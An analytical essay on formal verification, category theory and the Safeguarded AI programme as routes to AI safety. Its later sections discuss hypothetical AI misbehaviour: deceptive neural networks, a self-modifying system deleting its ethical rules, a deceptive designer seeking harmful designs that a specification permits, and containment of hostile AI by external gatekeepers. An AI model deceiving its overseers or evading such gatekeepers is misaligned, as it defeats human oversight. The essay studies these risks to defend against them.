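In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that any of this will produce strong guarantees about physical systems soon. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

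Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct at any temperature below 50. Engineers can also run a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to the backup controller when they diverge.

This works fairly well for a power grid, where the physics is familiar and operators take measurements all the time. But a sound model may have to allow for so many possibilities that it stops being useful. If it allows for any jump in demand, no controller will pass. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Ammann's own example is a table tennis robot that trained in a simulation where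 three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most humans, but Ammann grants that the springs have no certified margin of error. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, but leaves open whether a sound one can be.

The same commenter thought monitoring would be pointless if one had a real guarantee. That seems wrong to me, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is.

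Monitoring also matters more the longer a plan runs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, that bound is about 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days, so a controller would need fresh checks long before then.

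### People, biology and chatbots

Dickson has a stronger case when the model has to include people or living things. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is hard even to define, since a real photograph can mislead when somebody posts it out of context.

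Ammann replies that safety from viruses needs a much cruder model. One could check each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject anything that might let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover toxins, which can do harm without infecting anyone and which Dalrymple and colleagues include in their example. Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, suggests a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that the synthesis machine can make nothing else. This turns a biology problem into a problem about a machine, which is the kind Capucci wants to work on, though the board still has to get the biology right.

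To account for human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. Ammann thinks this approach suits cases where individual choices average out. That is mostly true of electricity customers, because one household's use hardly affects the grid, but not of a control-room operator who overrides the schedule.

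Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This is a smaller problem for Capucci than for someone using a chatbot over the internet, because a grid operator can inspect its own plant. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He also says that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proofs aren't about those weights.

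Most of these objections therefore do not apply to Capucci's goal. Dickson himself expects verified code to be valuable in power plants and water treatment. But the sceptical commenter fairly complains that advocates in the wider movement cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, and powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Capucci avoids this in his August 2025 comment by promising only better control of industrial processes. Success there would therefore not show that the method can contain a powerful general AI.

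### How the programme changed

Safeguarded AI originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought the skills the programme had planned to develop would mostly arrive without its help. ARIA abandoned the selection of a machine-learning team just before applications closed and moved the £18 million to tooling.

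The theory side shrank in the same month. According to Azimuth, all but a few teams lost their place in the main project and could do whatever they wanted. Myers had been supposed to integrate all their formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. The project kept a software core for programming with categories, the double operadic theory of systems and some example applications. Capucci's line of work survived, but with fewer formalisms to integrate, the project may be a weaker test of whether one language can accommodate them all. In August 2026, ARIA still described the long theory document as an intended output, due by September with Capucci among its authors.

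By the time of the May 2026 thesis, Ammann was programme director. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead. It is starting with cybersecurity, and hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027, so it has little time to reach energy. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

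Starting with software makes Dickson's main objection much weaker, because a processor's instructions are exactly defined, unlike the weather. It also leaves less need for category theory, because verifying a firewall doesn't require combining a model of its code with models of voltages or customers.

### Proofs of software written by AI

Verification of ordinary software is already moving fast without the programme. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи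 AI* (2026), an automatic process turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

A month earlier, Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), has 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate results.

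EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the software proofs cover particular entry points in a model of the processor and operating system. Not crashing is also a weak specification, since a program that exits immediately would meet it. Claude proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, by showing that it conforms to its published standard, which was possible because someone had already written that standard.

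OpenNET doesn't seem to have used category theory. The tools it names are Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Neither relies on the categorical theory of systems that Capucci works on.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving sooner than with modelling and specifying, and these results fit his prediction so far. They also suggest that Capucci's work could be most useful for systems that have no ready-made description, such as a grid run partly by a neural network. Claude could turn the software libraries' existing tests and standards into specifications, but describing such a grid means combining several kinds of mathematics.

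## Why do some alignment researchers doubt that abstract mathematics will help with frontier models?

No published critic seems to have addressed Capucci by name. The doubts are about the kind of work he does, and many come from short comments on forums and blogs. Alignment researchers mostly worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and want to know whether such a model is honest and what it is trying to do. Capucci wants to help run power grids, so doubts about frontier models can be correct without much weakening the case for his project.

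### New theorems or new wording?

One complaint is that category theorists restate what other people already knew. In *Category theory for data science*, Cook (2019) says category theory could be useful but is sceptical of most claimed applications. He quotes Colin McLarty's joke that Jean-Pierre Serre created concise tools, which Alexander Grothendieck and his co-workers "simplified into thousands of pages of category theory". Grothendieck put the longer versions to good use, but Cook thinks most people would get further with Serre's.

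Category theorists ask themselves this question too. *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?* (Pierre R, 2025) relays a professor's question about whether any non-trivial result about neural networks depends on a theorem from category theory, or whether category theory is just a concise language. James Deikun answered that probably no important result does, but because hardly any theory applies to AI used in practice. His answer is therefore little evidence of what category theory could do. Ryan Wisnesky compared category theory to group theory, which applies to anything symmetric even though a clever person can often manage without it.

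Baez replied that the value often lies more in software than in theorems, which often just show that the software makes sense. For example, the Topos Institute, which his former student Brendan Fong runs, has built a modelling program called CatColab on categorical ideas. This is a fair reply, but a modelling program should be judged by whether it saves engineers time or catches their mistakes, and Baez gives no evidence that the categorical ones do.

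There is at least one candidate for the sort of theorem the professor wanted. Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, generalises networks that respect symmetries. If someone rotates a photograph, for instance, the outline that such a network draws should rotate with it. A rotation can be undone, but Maruyama also allows maps that can't be, such as adding the electricity demand of two towns to get the demand of their region. For every map u from a to b, the network Φ must satisfy

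Y(u) ∘ Φₐ = Φ_b ∘ X(u),

where X(u) acts on the network's inputs and Y(u) on its outputs. In other words, adding before or after applying the network must give the same answer. Suppose the towns use 3 and 5 gigawatts. A network that doubles every number passes, since 6 + 10 = 2 × 8. A network that squares every number fails, since 9 + 25 is 34 and 8² is 64.

Maruyama proves that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous transformation that meets the condition. According to *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (2026), the approximation holds on finitely many objects at a time and on compact sets of inputs (roughly, closed and bounded ones). The category must also satisfy some mild technical conditions. Results for symmetry groups, ordered sets and graphs follow as special cases.

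A theorem this general would be hard to state without something like a category, but the difficult analysis may come from outside category theory. *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning* (2026) derives a related result from the older theorem that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The proof then makes the approximation symmetric. For quarter turns of an image, one could do this by running the network on all four rotated copies, rotating the outputs back and averaging them.

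These theorems show only that a suitable network exists. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, told the interviewer Will Petillo that one also has to ask what a network can learn through training. A safety researcher also needs to know what a particular network has learned.

### Do trained networks have clean parts?

Composition needs parts with interfaces. The layers that designers build into a network are such parts, since each passes numbers to the next, and the parametrised maps in Capucci's early work describe this exactly. But the same layers can make up an honest model or a deceptive one, depending on the weights, and it is much less clear whether what a model has learned also comes in parts.

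Much of the public argument about this has concerned Symbolica, the start-up that fired some of its category theorists. In *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a 2024 forum discussion, one sceptic expected an approach that learns only clean, composable abstractions to fail, citing the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human ideas about structure. A second participant replied that Symbolica's models were meant to learn, so the lesson might not apply if they could use more computing power. A narrower doubt was that structured methods may suit code and theorem proving but have a poor record on classification tasks with messy boundaries.

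Paul Lessard and Bruno Gavranović, who led the research (Gavranović has also written with Capucci), replied that Symbolica had started with hypergraph rewriting and turned to category theory when that proved unviable. They expected category theory to produce models that find more robust patterns and are easier to interpret and verify. Baez reports that the founder, George Morgan, was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. Nondisclosure agreements prevent the people who left from discussing what happened.

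This is weak evidence about the mathematics, because a founder can fire people whose ideas work, and nobody outside the company knows how well these ideas were working. The money investors put in after the change of direction is weak evidence for much the same reason.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, is a more direct way to look for parts. In a method called causal abstraction, researchers guess a simple algorithm that a network might be running, then interfere with the network to see whether it responds as the algorithm would. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers guess that it starts by adding the first two and storing their sum in a certain group of neurons. On 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. The researchers then run it on 4, 5 and 6, copy the state of those neurons, and paste it into the first run. If the guess is right, the stored sum changes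 from 3 to 9 and the network outputs 12.

Category theorists should find this familiar. Interfering and then simplifying has to give the same result as simplifying and then interfering, which is close to the rule that Capucci and Myers use to transfer certificates between models. Yet when Ardalan (2025) asked category theorists about one such framework in *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability*, he wasn't sure what the categories would be. People replied with some papers on causal abstraction, but nobody described a discovery about a network that had needed the categorical version. No short algorithm will match a frontier model exactly, so the categorical version could still help researchers who simplify in several stages work out how far the errors can build up.

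Kosoy offers some hope that neural networks have parts to find. She speculates that deep learning works across such different kinds of data partly because the world is made of parts that separate by scale. If so, a network that models the world well might learn similar parts, but she says no theory explains this yet.

### Theories of agents

Kosoy works in agent foundations, where researchers look for a mathematical theory of agents. She uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans, which covers humans and aliens as well as AI. Capucci's engineering project doesn't need such a theory, since a grid operator already knows what the controller is for and only has to show that it does its job. The two fields share some mathematics, and Jonty Male observed in Moby-Dick's discussion that agent foundations increasingly uses tools from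 applied category theory.

In May 2021, the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment theory, brought category theorists and safety researchers together for an online summit. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes a recurring exchange. A safety researcher would say that people need to control AI, and somebody, often a category theorist, would ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh, a category theorist, sympathised with such questions but could see why they were frustrating. In most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists didn't go on to offer tools.

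Hirsh thinks the questions could still be productive, because mathematicians have often resolved paradoxes by replacing a sweeping assumption with extra structure. Russell's paradox arises if any description defines a set, and disappears if mathematicians can only build new sets from existing ones by certain rules. Perhaps "control" and "intelligence" need similar treatment. One talk at the summit did something like this for causation with Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, which can establish some causal relationships from statistical data without taking the variables as given. Stuart Armstrong presented models of the world as a category, but it remained unclear which maps between the models to allow, and category theory can do little without those maps. Hirsh suggested a second summit to test whether any of the abstractions were useful for these questions.

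John Wentworth, who also spoke there, studies natural abstractions. The idea is that different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, because those concepts summarise what matters from far away. For example, temperature and pressure summarise most of what is useful to know about a gas's molecules from across the room. Wentworth has warned that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused, and he wants to work out the core theory of agency first. He therefore more or less agrees with the sceptics about usefulness in the near term.

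Kosoy's defence of theory is that nobody can safely extrapolate from experiments without it. A trend may hold for years and then break when systems pass some threshold, and by then it could be too late to correct the mistake. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study dangerous ones before anybody builds them. She sees three ways this could pay off:

- Her theory of agents could join up with a future theory of deep learning.
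- It could lead to a new kind of AI that people understand from the start.
- Researchers could prove things about simple algorithms and design practical ones by analogy.

This is a good argument for theory, but not for category theory in particular. Her own programme draws on learning theory, algorithmic information theory and control theory.

There are doubts within agent foundations too. *We are confused about agency*, a forum post by someone who works in the field, argues for focusing on specific problems, such as how one system can reliably let another correct it. In the comments, its author calls AI safety fundamentally an engineering problem and notes that even agents with a sound theoretical basis tend to become opaque as they run. A critic replied that far more science than engineering remains to be done, and compared the field's progress towards safe AI to getting about as far as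 the rocket equation on the way to a moon landing.

Another point from the discussion, this one in Capucci's favour, is that it's often easier to design something that works predictably than to verify an arbitrary thing. An engineer can pick a controller that is easy to check, but a safety researcher usually has to work with a frontier model as it is.

### Will the theory arrive in time?

According to Kosoy, MIRI turned from theory to outreach and policy because it expected dangerous AI to arrive before the theory was ready. She disagreed and thought it was probably still several decades away, which now looks optimistic. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple recalls that in 2022 his own plan had a timeline of five to ten years, which some people thought absurdly fast. He now considers even that too slow for the plan's original purpose,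 which was to keep anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, replies that AI may finish research that humans start. People could use even a very incomplete theory to direct the research of future AIs, and without one they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement.

One commenter on the same post granted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but thought short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. The commenter argued that it takes time away from work on existing models or policy, and that a misguided theory could entrench bad ideas. Others debated whether AI companies would use computing power for research their leaders don't care about, or whether outsiders could do it with public models.

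A recent experiment bears on both the alternatives and the value of human ideas. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

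(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 91% honest answers would score 0.85. Anthropic reports the same figure for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

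The human ideas came from 28 experienced researchers and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, though Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also made a comparison that is more relevant to Nesov's argument. They started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is only mild evidence against Nesov, because the agents could measure their progress on benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for whether a definition of agency is correct.

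*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

Formal mathematics has an advantage here because a small trusted program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. ARIA similarly argues that a proof about code is harder to game than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far AI can already take such work once people have settled on the statement to prove. Nesov's argument therefore applies fairly well to Capucci's research, since AI could extend his specification languages and a computer could check the proofs. It applies less well to agent foundations, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the definitions, because a proof checker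 can't be used to judge whether a definition is good.

### Checking an answer without trusting its author

Alex, a commenter in Baez's discussion, objected that neural networks can be deceptive, and would still want to know what goes on inside them even if the theory were ready in time. Moby-Dick has a related worry, that a system able to modify its own code could delete any ethical rules in it. A gatekeeper avoids that problem as long as it runs outside the system and the system can't tamper with it.

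The reply to Alex is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, which is the idea behind the gatekeeper. Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, and it doesn't matter how or why someone found the factors. Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use without making it safe because they put it inside a containment vessel. The contained AI would produce software or small single-purpose networks, with proofs attached.

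This is a good answer for Capucci's controllers. If the certificate is valid and the model of the grid is right, the goals of the AI that designed the controller don't matter.

The AI's goals still matter, because a deceptive designer would look for harmful designs that the specification happens to allow, while an honest one might only find them by accident. The proof of uniqueness that Ammann describes would close this gap. To get one for something as simple as a face mask, Dalrymple imagines a ranked list of about 50 criteria, many of which matter only as tiebreakers. He guesses that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks where people could write such a specification. Even if he's right, that probably excludes most of what people ask frontier models to do, such as giving advice, where nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer correct.

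The container must also be secure. Dalrymple calls this the easy part, but says current technology can't yet meet the highest security standard he has in mind. He accepts that talking to a hostile superintelligence would end badly, so his proposal is the opposite of a chatbot with millions of users.

A container also doesn't help against people who don't use one. Dalrymple has given up on a general agreement to use containers, and thinks it is too late to avoid rogue AI. He now hopes that many well-aligned AIs will use formal tools to prove things to one another and form a coalition against the rogue ones. The coalition requires somebody to first produce AIs with good goals. Dalrymple thinks this is already happening, but his evidence comes from his own conversations with models, and he admits he can't pass it on to anyone else. The proof tools wouldn't supply those goals, so Alex's objection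 still applies to the AIs in the coalition.
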